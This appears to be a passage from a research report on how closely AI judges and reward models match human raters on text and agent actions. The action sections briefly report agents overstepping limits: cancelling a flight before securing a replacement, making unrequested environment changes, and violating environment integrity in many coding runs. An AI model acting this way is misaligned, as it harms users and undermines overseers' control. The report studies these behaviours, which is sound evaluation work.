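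*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a similar level of agreement for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't explain the level of agreement.

These rates limit how closely any judge can match a single rater. Suppose two raters agree on 72% of pairs, and a judge always picks the answer that most people prefer. If about 83% of people prefer the same answer on each pair, the judge will match a randomly chosen rater about 83% of the time. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, the match rate will be only 72%. A reported match of 95% on such data would suggest a mistake in the test.

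### What a majority label discards

Developers usually collect a few labels per item and keep only the most common one. This removes some individual errors. In the 2020 summarization data, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time.

A majority label hides how divided the raters were. If five raters label a comment by majority vote, it gets the label "toxic" whether they vote 5–0 or 3–2. When the vote is 3–2, an AI judge that calls the comment harmless is counted as wrong, although two of the five raters agree with it.

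A reward model trained on labels from raters who disagree can favour one answer too strongly. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2, where people score answers from 1 to 5. The model's scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. The difference was only 0.86 points when most raters had called the pair a tie, so the model scored pairs with sharp disagreement more like pairs with agreement than like ties.

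Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem, but using a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer helped. It scored 0.16 higher at telling pairs of answers that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A preference label also omits how much each person cares. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count. This in effect rewards an answer for how often it beats the alternatives. Suppose 60 of 100 raters slightly prefer a blunt answer and 40 find it seriously upsetting. The reward model will favour the blunt answer, even if the 40 lose far more than the 60 gain.

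### How many raters does an item need?

With money for 1,000 labels, a developer could ask one person about each of 1,000 items or ten people about each of 100. For an average score, the first plan is better. If N is the number of items and K the number of raters per item, the variance of the average is:

variance = (variation between items) / N + (variation between raters) / (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the second term is the same under both plans. The first term grows as N shrinks. If both kinds of variation equal 1, the variance is 0.002 with one rater per item and 0.011 with ten. The formula assumes each label comes from a different person.

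A developer who wants to know how opinion divides on each item may need many raters per item. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, the share measured with five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 raters.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted their simulator to five sets of human labels on toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. One simulated model answered with the same probabilities as people, while the other's probabilities were 30% noise. They then looked for the smallest budget that could reliably show which model was better.

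The answer depended on the scoring metric. Accuracy compares each model's most common answer with the majority label. Total variation takes the difference, for each label, between the share of people who chose it and how often the model chose it, then adds up these differences. If 60% of people label a comment "toxic" and 40% label it "not toxic", a model that always says "toxic" has perfect accuracy but a total variation of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

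On the toxicity data, accuracy needed 2,500 labels and worked best with one rater per comment, while total variation needed only 1,000 labels and worked best with 120 raters per comment. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the study as showing that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item, but that advice applies mainly to measures that account for the spread of opinion.

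The simulation is an imperfect guide to collecting labels. At 120 labels per comment, a thousand labels cover only about eight comments, too few to represent what most judges will rate. The simulated models also answered each item as many times as the human raters did, whereas developers often run a judge only once per item. Pandita and colleagues didn't have the budget to check their results by collecting new labels.

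They also treated every label as independent, but a strict rater will be strict on every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real labels while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for this raised the budget needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500. On the chatbot safety data, accuracy now worked best with 40 raters per item, so one rater per item isn't always best, even for accuracy.

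*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also provides evidence for using more items. Rankings were more stable when raters labelled every document once than when they labelled half as many documents twice. This fits the formula for averages, but the comparison was only between one and two raters per document, so it doesn't show whether fifty would help.

A developer who needs both the average opinion and the spread can collect a few labels for most items and many labels for a random subset. The early preference projects did something similar. In 2019, 5% of the questions went to five raters each, and in 2020, about 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool.

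### When users want different things

Even a perfect estimate of average opinion may not help a user whose needs differ from the average. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models and AI judges adapt when a prompt makes those needs clear. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then a separate prompt to suit each answer. One prompt about the meaning of "armed robbery", for example, asks for a precise legal definition, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

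Of the 24 reward models and judges tested, the best chose the more suitable of two answers 69.97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result for picking the right answer out of four was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Many choices also depended on how the prompt was worded. Zhou and Li worded each prompt three ways without changing its meaning. The most accurate reward model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three versions in 58% of cases. A much larger language model, prompted to rank the answers, was about as accurate but kept the same order in only 16% of cases.

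RMGAP's prompts describe what the user wants, so it doesn't test whether a reward model can infer an unstated preference. Some of its items may also have no clear right answer, because language models wrote the material and the researchers checked only a fifth of it by hand.

Reward models also differ in the values they encode, so replacing one with another may change whose preferences count. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. The rankings differed sharply, even between models from the same developer. Words for identity groups, including Black people and Jews, received systematically low scores, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful content.

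A developer can find out whose judgement an AI judge reproduces by measuring its agreement with each group of raters separately, as Omar and colleagues did with AltRA-Test. Suppose 70% of the raters belong to group A and 30% to group B, and the judge agrees with A's raters 85% of the time and with B's 60% of the time. The pooled figure is 77.5%, which describes neither group. The developer also needs to measure how often the raters within each group agree with one another. If B's raters agree with one another 85% of the time, the judge is missing something they share.

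Comparing groups of raters requires knowing who the raters are and having enough of them in each group. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey about themselves in the 2020 summary project, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. That is only about six Filipino raters, too few to represent their country. Some public datasets are better suited to this comparison. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, and D3code has 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by 4,309 people from 21 countries.

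### When the judge is right and the raters are wrong

Raters can also miss errors that a judge catches, as when paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Agreement with the raters is then the wrong test, because the judge scores lower when it correctly disagrees with them.

How much rater error matters depends on whether raters make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the judge on 95%. If their mistakes are independent, the judge agrees with a rater 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of the time, while two raters agree with each other 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Comparing these agreement rates correctly ranks the judge above a human rater.

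Now suppose all the raters are wrong about the same 30% of questions. They agree with one another every time, while the judge still agrees with them only 68% of the time. A test based on agreement would reject this judge in favour of one that copied all their mistakes. Adding more raters who make the same mistakes wouldn't help.

A developer can avoid this by scoring both the judge and the raters against a better standard. The developer can, for instance, plant errors, such as a changed figure in a correct summary, and count how many each finds. The test must also include unaltered summaries to measure false alarms. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and they may become recognisable over time. In the 2019 project, the hidden test items resembled the real ones at first but became distinguishable as training changed the policy's outputs.

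When the correct answers are already known, both human and AI judgements can be checked against them. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024) compared the judgements of three former maths teachers and GPT-4o with records of whether students were correct at the end of tutoring sessions. The teachers were only slightly more accurate than GPT-4o. However, they were marking GPT-4o's labels as right or wrong, which may have drawn their judgements towards the model's.

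Later outcomes can also settle a disagreement. If a judge approves a code change that two reviewers rejected, the developer can see whether it causes a failure. But outcomes take time, and a change that nobody releases has none. Outcomes can also be hard to interpret. The astronomy raters were labelling outcomes, and they agreed only slightly with one another (a kappa of 0.17).

When there is no recorded correct answer, someone with more time or knowledge can settle disagreements. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, two annotators coded each paper and agreed 89.83% of the time on the main question. A third reviewer decided whenever they differed. When a judge is compared with raters, the adjudicator should be an expert who doesn't know which verdict came from the judge. The expert should also review a random sample of cases where the judge and the raters agree, because both may have missed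 the same error.

These methods only work for questions with a checkable answer. There is no error to plant when the question is whether a poem is charming, and an expert's view on whether the necklace answer should be long or short is only one more opinion. For such questions, people's preferences are the standard, so the developer has to go back to measuring agreement, including the spread of opinion and differences between groups.

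Many outputs raise questions of both fact and preference. A medical answer can give the wrong dose in a tone that some patients like and others find cold. The developer can check the dose against a reference and ask patients separately about the tone.

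## On which kinds of content do judges match people?

Judges match people best on questions with a clear right answer and worst on questions that experts answer from experience. The evidence is uneven, because some studies compare a judge with people's choices while others compare it with answers known to be right or wrong. Many studies also don't report how often people agree with one another, which makes a judge's disagreements with people hard to interpret.

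### The six domains of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and AI judges on 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. In five of the domains, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The wrong answers in one of these domains, Focus, are off topic or unresponsive. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and gives the correct answers similar scores.

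The table shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average (84.1), and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI judge (79.5).

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers set the right answer | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked each answer | 66.3 | 61.9 |
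| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | A model answered altered prompts to produce the wrong answers | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual writing and checking, with some AI help | 81.2 | 81.1 |

These scores show that an average can hide large differences. Gemini led by 12 points in mathematics, perhaps because it can work through a problem before it chooses, while a reward model produces a score directly. Skywork led by 18 points on Focus. The scores come from the 2025 paper, so they don't cover the strongest current judges.

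The scores are also lower than they would be on a test with two answers, because a model has to rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones. If it ranked the correct answer above each wrong one 87% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get only 0.87³ ≈ 66% of the items right.

RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether a model is right, so a developer needs human choices on the same kind of material to find out whether the model agrees with people.

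### Mathematics and code

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with votes from Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed chatbots and pick the better answer. One was Arena's own model, trained on more than five million human comparisons, and the other was a public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The researchers left out ties, so random guessing would match the voter 50% of the time.

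| Kind of question | Pairs | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday queries | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

With samples of this size, the margin of error for Arena's model is about 6 points in the first three rows and about 4 points in the last. The model does better in mathematics than in the other classes by too much for noise to explain, but the differences among the other three classes could be noise.

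The reward model matches Arena votes less well on coding than on mathematics, although a program can test both. An Arena vote records which answer a user preferred, and the user may not have run the code. Some users probably voted for a clear explanation or a familiar style. The reward model didn't run the code either, because it scores an answer in a single pass. A developer who wants to know whether code works should run tests, and use a judge for things tests don't cover, such as readability.

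DualEval doesn't report how often two voters agree, so it is unclear how much the 87.5% match could improve. The choice of judge also matters a great deal on questions with known answers, as the wide range of JudgeBench results showed.

### Factual accuracy

LMUnit, an AI judge from Contextual AI, had the highest factuality score among the leading models in RewardBench 2, at 87.2%. That may overstate how well judges detect false statements, because language models also supplied the labels. Malik and colleagues had two models assess each answer, kept it only if both gave the same verdict, and then spot-checked the results. If both models missed an error, a judge that missed it too would get credit. The excluded answers were probably also the hardest to judge.

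Comparisons with human labels have their own problems here. The grading scale was used in different ways in SummEval, and raters disagreed in VeriTrail.

A judge can check a claim against a document or rely on what it learned in training. Relying on training is riskier when the judge and the model it grades come from the same family, because they may share gaps in knowledge. In medicine, developers seldom give the judge documents to check against. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found only six in which the judge could consult retrieved material such as clinical guidelines or patient records.

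### Precise instructions

In RewardBench 2, judges did worst on instructions such as answering without the letter "u". Among the leading models, Skywork scored highest at 66.3%, and Claude Opus 4 reached only 41.9%. The weak result in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* came from the same domain.

A short program can check these instructions almost perfectly, so a developer doesn't need a judge for them. The low scores still matter when a prompt combines several requirements. For example, a judge may approve a well-written answer of 300 words when the user asked for at most 200. It is better to count the words with a program and ask the judge only about the writing.

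The precise-instructions domain has only constraints that a program can verify. Many instructions, such as "keep the tone friendly" or "don't go into too much detail", are too vague to verify this way, so the domain's scores are weak evidence of how well judges handle them.

### Everyday chat and creative writing

General chat has the best human baseline. On MT-Bench, the best judges seemed to agree with experts about as often as experts agreed with one another.

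The 74.2% match on everyday queries in DualEval may also be close to the limit. If Arena voters disagree with each other as often as the raters in the 2020 summary project did, no judge could match a single voter more than about 83% of the time.

The public reward model did much worse, matching only 59.6% of everyday votes. Yet in the Focus domain of RewardBench 2, the same model picked the on-topic answer out of four 96.4% of the time. This is probably because the wrong answers in that domain miss the point of the prompt, while two chatbots on Arena usually both answer the question. A reward model can therefore be very good at rejecting bad answers but poor at choosing between two decent ones.

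That weakness affects rankings. When Li, Huang and colleagues ranked 18 chatbots on everyday queries, the rankings based on the public model and on Arena's model had a correlation of only 0.25. In the other three classes, where they also used test questions with known answers, the correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. A developer who ranks chatbots with a reward model alone should check that a second reward model gives a similar ranking.

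Judges remain largely untested on creative writing. The Focus domain includes requests for writing, but a model can pass by detecting that a story is off topic, even if it can't tell a good story from a dull one. DualEval's everyday queries may include some creative requests, but the study gives no separate results for them. Readers also differ in what they enjoy, so a useful test would need several raters for each piece and a measure of how much they disagreed.

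### Safety and refusals

Several reward models scored above 95% on safety in RewardBench 2, but this domain tests a narrow skill. According to the paper, each item has one answer that declines the request and three that comply. A model that always preferred a refusal would get a perfect score, so the result doesn't show whether a judge would wrongly penalise a chatbot for answering a harmless question, such as one about household chemicals.

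Malik and colleagues also tried to be conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. That makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves out the cases on which a developer most needs guidance. A judge that does well on one safety question may not do well on another. Some of the judges Omar and colleagues tested could replace a human rater on chatbot safety, but none could on the severity of hate speech.

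### Dietetics and mental health

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about AI judges in expert fields in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, and wrote 25 questions for each field. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and GPT-4 and the experts chose the better answer.

| Comparison | Dietetics | Mental health |
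|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts, ordinary prompt | 64% | 60% |
| Judge and experts, prompt to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay people, ordinary prompt | 80% | 80% |

The apparent 4-point gain from telling the judge to act as an expert may come from a single changed verdict in each field, since one question out of 25 is 4% and all the judge's figures are multiples of 4%.

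The experts and the judge, GPT-4, gave different kinds of explanations. Dietitians objected to misleading claims about nutrients, and a psychologist called it harmful to suggest a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems and mainly restated what the answers contained. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that too much detail could overwhelm a client.

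The judge agreed with lay people more often than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train language models mostly on lay people's preferences. If so, testing a judge on crowdworkers' labels would make it look better at judging expert work than it is. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Clinical records and medical reasoning

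Later medical studies found higher agreement on some tasks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies and reported agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 for partly structured tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning.

These ranges mix different statistics, so they are only roughly comparable. The two ends of the lowest range appear to come from MedHELM and HealthBench, large medical benchmarks that used different measures. The general pattern is still plausible, because a judge can check a summary against the patient's record, but assessing a treatment recommendation may require knowledge that isn't in any document the judge is given.

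Clinical summaries are an example of content on which AI judges match people well. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the OpenAI model o3-mini graded summaries with a rubric designed for clinical documentation. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with those of human evaluators (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854). This measure is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls as their scores for the same summary diverge.

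In HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, physicians wrote separate criteria for each medical conversation. A grader only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. One criterion might require the answer to name a particular drug and dose. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report agreement as macro F1, where 1 is perfect. This measure gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, so a grader can't score well just by giving the more common verdict. They report that the grader's agreement with physicians ranged from 0.572 to 0.706, while physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.569 to 0.730.

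The HealthBench grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, which is only moderately. This supports using the grader in place of a single physician, but it doesn't show that either is usually right.

MedHELM had a similar result with broader questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity. A jury of several models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. The jury may have had a slight advantage because combining several scores reduces random error.

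Many medical judges have had much weaker checks. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 studies, of which 13 involved no human experts and the others had a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 tested for bias, and only one tested whether the judge treated demographic groups fairly. The evidence also covers some medical tasks better than others. The larger review by Li, Li and colleagues included 54 studies of clinical decisions, of which 19 concerned diagnosis and screening, but only eight concerned treatment and five safety and quality.

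### Legal research

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied Bloomberg Law systems that find legal documents and summarise them to answer a question. They used 117 real queries from users such as attorneys and librarians. People and language models graded the relevance of the documents and the quality of the answers from 1 to 4.

GPT-4o was closest to the human raters. It gave exactly the same grade 56% of the time. Its kappa was only 0.35, but its Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 and its Gwet's AC2 was 0.78. AC2 is another chance-corrected measure, designed to be more stable when some grades are much more common than others. Both alpha and AC2 can give partial credit for near misses, so the higher scores probably mean that GPT-4o's grades often differed from people's by only one point.

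Such differences may not matter when comparing two search systems over thousands of queries, but they matter more if a lawyer sees only documents graded 3 or above. Five other models did worse on every measure, with exact agreement between 26% and 42%, though some were older, such as Llama 2. Exact agreement of 56% could be close to the human level on a four-point scale, but checking this would require knowing how often Bloomberg's human raters gave the same grade as one another.

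The finding covers search results and short summaries. BenGER's mixed results on problems in German law suggest that other legal work may differ.

### Clinical advice in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, July 2026) reports one of the most demanding tests. Rwandan community health workers wrote questions like those they might ask when treating patients, and five language models and local clinicians answered them. Six Rwandan doctors graded about 3,000 answers to 524 questions on 11 criteria, using a scale from 1 to 5. Two doctors graded each answer and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point.

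Five AI judges received the same criteria and four examples of human scores. The researchers called a judge equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with scores equivalent to the doctors' on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, matched them on three, and the other judges on two or fewer. Combining the judges into a jury, with weights chosen to fit the doctors' scores, raised the best result to five. The researchers chose the weights and measured the result on the same data, so a jury might do worse on new answers.

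Even the four matches are limited evidence of agreement, because the test compares expected scores. Suppose doctors give half the answers a 3 and half a 5, while a judge gives every answer a 4. Their averages are identical, although they never agree. On individual answers, the average kappa (a version that gives partial credit for near misses) was 0.22 between an AI judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors, and 0.53 between two AI judges. The discussions probably raised agreement between doctors, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.32 might be smaller if they had worked alone.

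The five judges' scores were much closer to each other than to the doctors' scores, so a developer could easily mistake the judges' agreement for evidence that their scores were right.

All the judges failed at rating demographic bias, which is when an answer treats people differently because of characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity. Nearly all of them gave every answer a perfect score, although the doctors found some bias. A judge that gives every answer the same score can't identify the biased ones.

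GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors on 8 of the 11 criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on 8. The judges were better at noticing missing information than irrelevant information. Three of them favoured longer answers much more than the doctors did, despite instructions to ignore length. A one-standard-deviation increase in length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 3.38 for Gemini and 2.57 for Claude, but only 1.20 for the doctors and GPT-5. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 judges, so a developer can't assume that a bias absent from chatbot comparisons will be absent from medical grading.

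Despite these problems, AI judges are tempting because they are much cheaper. A doctor's assessment cost $9.17 per answer, while Claude's cost about 12 cents. Williams and colleagues suggest that juries might be acceptable for screening out clearly unsuitable models, but they think it is too early to stop using human experts.

### Languages with little training data

The Rwandan study also tested the judges in Kinyarwanda, the country's national language, which has far less written training material than English. Most judges' scores differed more from the doctors' scores in Kinyarwanda than in English. The average gap grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude. Gemini's gap grew by 0.10, but the uncertainty range included no change. The gap shrank by 0.13 for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

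MedGemma became more lenient in Kinyarwanda and GPT-5 became harsher, so a developer can't correct for the language by adding the same amount to every judge's score. The jury that gave all five judges equal weight hardly changed, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It was still a poor judge, since in English its scores were equivalent to human scores on only one criterion.

Only 108 of the study's 524 questions were in the Kinyarwanda part, and they differed from the questions in the other part, so some of the change could come from the questions rather than the language. A better test would have bilingual experts and judges grade the same answers in both languages. Kinyarwanda also can't represent the thousands of other languages with little training data.

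### What separates strong classes from weak ones

A checkable answer helps only if the judge can check it. Agreement in DualEval was highest on mathematics. In RewardBench 2, however, models struggled to verify whether responses followed precise instructions, which a program could check easily. Before using a judge on content with checkable answers, a developer should therefore see whether a program can check them instead.

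Giving the judge a reference answer or specific criteria may also help. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI reported human-level grading on all 34 HealthBench criteria it assessed, using GPT-4.1, an older model than most of their own judges. The HealthBench grader only had to look for content that a physician had already decided a good answer should contain, while the judge in Rwanda had to assess whether an answer reflected medical consensus without that guidance.

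Narrow questions probably contributed too. HealthBench graders decide whether an answer meets a criterion, while graders in the Rwandan study rated a broad quality from 1 to 5. But narrow questions don't remove all disagreement, since physicians agreed only moderately on HealthBench's yes-or-no verdicts.

The two studies also used different judges, questions and definitions of a match, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each factor matters. A developer could find out by grading the same answers twice, once with a broad rubric and once with specific criteria, and comparing both sets of scores with experts' scores.

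Local and tacit knowledge is the hardest factor to assess. Williams and colleagues think judges differ from doctors mainly because the judges lack knowledge of the clinical setting that the rubric didn't supply. This fits the judges' failure on demographic bias, which may depend on knowing how an answer would affect particular groups in Rwanda. But the judges did not fail in the same way on the criterion about understanding the local context, so there may be another cause, such as a tendency to report bias only when it is explicit.

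The public Skywork model's results on Focus and Arena suggest that the difference in quality between the answers also affects how well a judge matches people. A developer who tests a judge on good answers paired with obviously bad ones will overestimate how well the judge can choose between answers of similar quality.

### The evidence by class

The table gives the best recent result for each class. A dash means that no human baseline accompanies the result.

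| Class | Best recent evidence | Human baseline | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 87.5% of 120 human choices (DualEval) | – | How often voters agree |
| Code | 73.9% of 195 human choices (DualEval) | – | Votes don't show whether code works |
| Factual accuracy | 87.2% correct out of four answers (Malik and colleagues) | – | Language models supplied the labels |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% correct out of four answers (Malik and colleagues) | – | Instructions that a program can't check |
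| General chat | Kappa of 0.38–0.51 on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | Kappa of 0.49 | The two samples differ |
| Creative writing | No sound study identified | – | Treat as untested |
| Safety and refusals | Above 95% for several models (Malik and colleagues) | – | Harmless requests and disputed cases |
| Clinical documentation | 0.82–0.93 on various measures (Li, Akhtar and colleagues) | Varies by study | Many studies had few or no experts |
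| Medical conversations | Macro F1 of 0.57–0.71 on HealthBench (Li, Akhtar and colleagues) | 0.57–0.73 | Physicians often disagree |
| Dietetics and mental health | 68% and 64% in 2024 (Szymanski and colleagues) | 75% and 72% | Old judge and only 25 questions per field |
| Legal research | 56% exact agreement, kappa of 0.35 (Pradhan and colleagues) | – | Current judges and other legal work |
| Clinical advice in Rwanda | Best judge matched doctors on 4 of 11 criteria; average kappa of 0.22 across judges (Williams and colleagues) | Kappa of 0.32 | No judge detected demographic bias |
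| Languages with little training data | Most judges moved further from doctors in Kinyarwanda (Williams and colleagues) | – | One language and 108 questions |

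## On which kinds of action do judges match or beat people?

Judges match people best on questions they can answer from a visible record, such as which files an agent opened. They do worse on whether the agent did what the user wanted, or had permission to do it. In one large test, an AI judge caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but the danger was obvious and the people were clicking through routine requests.

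### How judging an action differs from judging a text

A judge that approves actions has to decide in advance, because an action can do harm as soon as it runs. A developer can grade an answer after it is written and discard a bad one before anyone uses it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some models left the traveller without a flight because they cancelled it before finding that no suitable seat was available, though they then reported the problem accurately.

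Liu and colleagues sort an agent's tools by what they can change. Lookup tools only read, verify tools only check, and commit tools alter something. Of the 541 tools in their test environments, 176 were commit tools. Some commit tools have effects that are easier to undo than others. A developer can restore an edited file from version control, but nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it.

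Permission matters as much as reversibility, but a judge often can't tell from the command alone whether an action is permitted. Anthropic gives the example of uploading code to a repository, which is routine if the repository belongs to the user's team and a leak if it is public. The judge needs to know where the code is going and what the user asked for.

Whether a step is safe can also depend on earlier steps. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cook who wants to cut salad vegetables on an empty board, which is safe unless the cook prepared raw chicken on the board earlier and hasn't cleaned it. The paper's cases are short conversations with chatbots, but an agent's history can run to hundreds of steps, and the detail that makes the next step wrong may appear only once.

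### What an agent did

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had AI judges review the logs of coding agents. Three people independently labelled 200 runs, and the majority label was the standard. The table shows the results for Gemini-3-Flash, the judge with the highest average agreement.

| Question about the run | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the required files and no others? | 96.5% | 0.85 |
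| Did it change its environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Did it use excessive resources? | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Did it carry out the task as instructed? | 72.0% | 0.37 |

The result on files is strong by both measures. The judge had a list of the required files and only needed to look for them in the log. The choice of judge still mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each agreed with people on 85% of runs, but their kappas were only 0.08 and −0.01.

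The 92.5% agreement on changes to the environment, such as installing packages nobody asked for, is misleading. If both statistics come from the same 200 runs, they imply that people found a violation in only one run, and that Gemini-3-Flash missed it and flagged 14 others. A judge that never flagged anything would then have agreed with people 99.5% of the time.

Do and colleagues correctly attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations, but a sample with only one violation can't show whether a judge detects them. They still use Gemini-3-Flash as the judge when they report that one agent violated the integrity of its environment in 53% of its runs on tasks such as testing code. That figure needs a separate check, in which people label enough of the flagged runs to show how many are real violations.

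The weak result on following instructions is easier to interpret, because failures were common enough to measure. The other two judges did worse, with kappas slightly below zero. Do and colleagues think judges struggle because they have to track every action through a long log and decide whether the combined result meets the request. Their test doesn't separate the length of the log from the difficulty of the question. A developer could separate them by comparing agreement on short and long runs of the same task.

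### Progress through a long task

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen. They divided each of 305 tasks into about nine subgoals, which the agent had to complete in order. People labelled every step, and a second person independently labelled the same steps. The table compares the second person with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, which tied for the best average among the judges. The scores are macro F1, from 0 to 100.

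| Question about each step | Second person | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge nearly matched people at identifying what the agent was trying to do and whether it had finished. The completion score may overstate the judge's accuracy, because each question counted only when the judge had answered the previous one correctly. But the judge also got the final status right for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the second person.

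Feasibility was much harder to judge. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while the judge did so in 5.1%. The judge scored 61.9, a modest improvement on the score of about 46 it would get by calling every subgoal feasible. The same model did better with reasoning switched off, marking 9.7% of cases as infeasible and scoring 67.5.

Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. A menu option may seem missing until someone opens the right submenu, and a step that adds a feature but introduces a bug may or may not count as progress. Subjectivity can explain only part of the gap, because people still agreed closely on both questions, with kappas of 0.85 and 0.87.

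In practice, a judge may let an agent keep trying to do something impossible. But the judge is a cheap substitute for a human annotator in measuring how far an agent got. It cost about 82 cents per task, while an annotator needed 5 to 20 hours.

### Risk and permission

People may agree on whether an action was dangerous but disagree on whether it was useful. In *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), people scored agents' runs from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and for the risk of the tool calls. Two people gave the same risk score 91.5% of the time but the same helpfulness score only 49.6%.

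If scores one point apart also count as agreement, the agreement rate for helpfulness rises to 68.2%. That is still low, since two people choosing scores at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. The rate for risk barely changes, from 91.5% to 91.7%. When people disagreed about risk, their scores nearly always differed by at least two points, so these were serious disagreements about whether an action was safe.

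The AI judge's score was within one point of a person's in 96.7% of comparisons for risk and 91.0% for helpfulness. Both figures are higher than the agreement between people, but the samples differ, so this doesn't show that the judge is better than a second person. The measure also counts some opposite verdicts as agreement, such as when the judge gives a run 2, which is a pass, and a person gives it 1, which is a fail.

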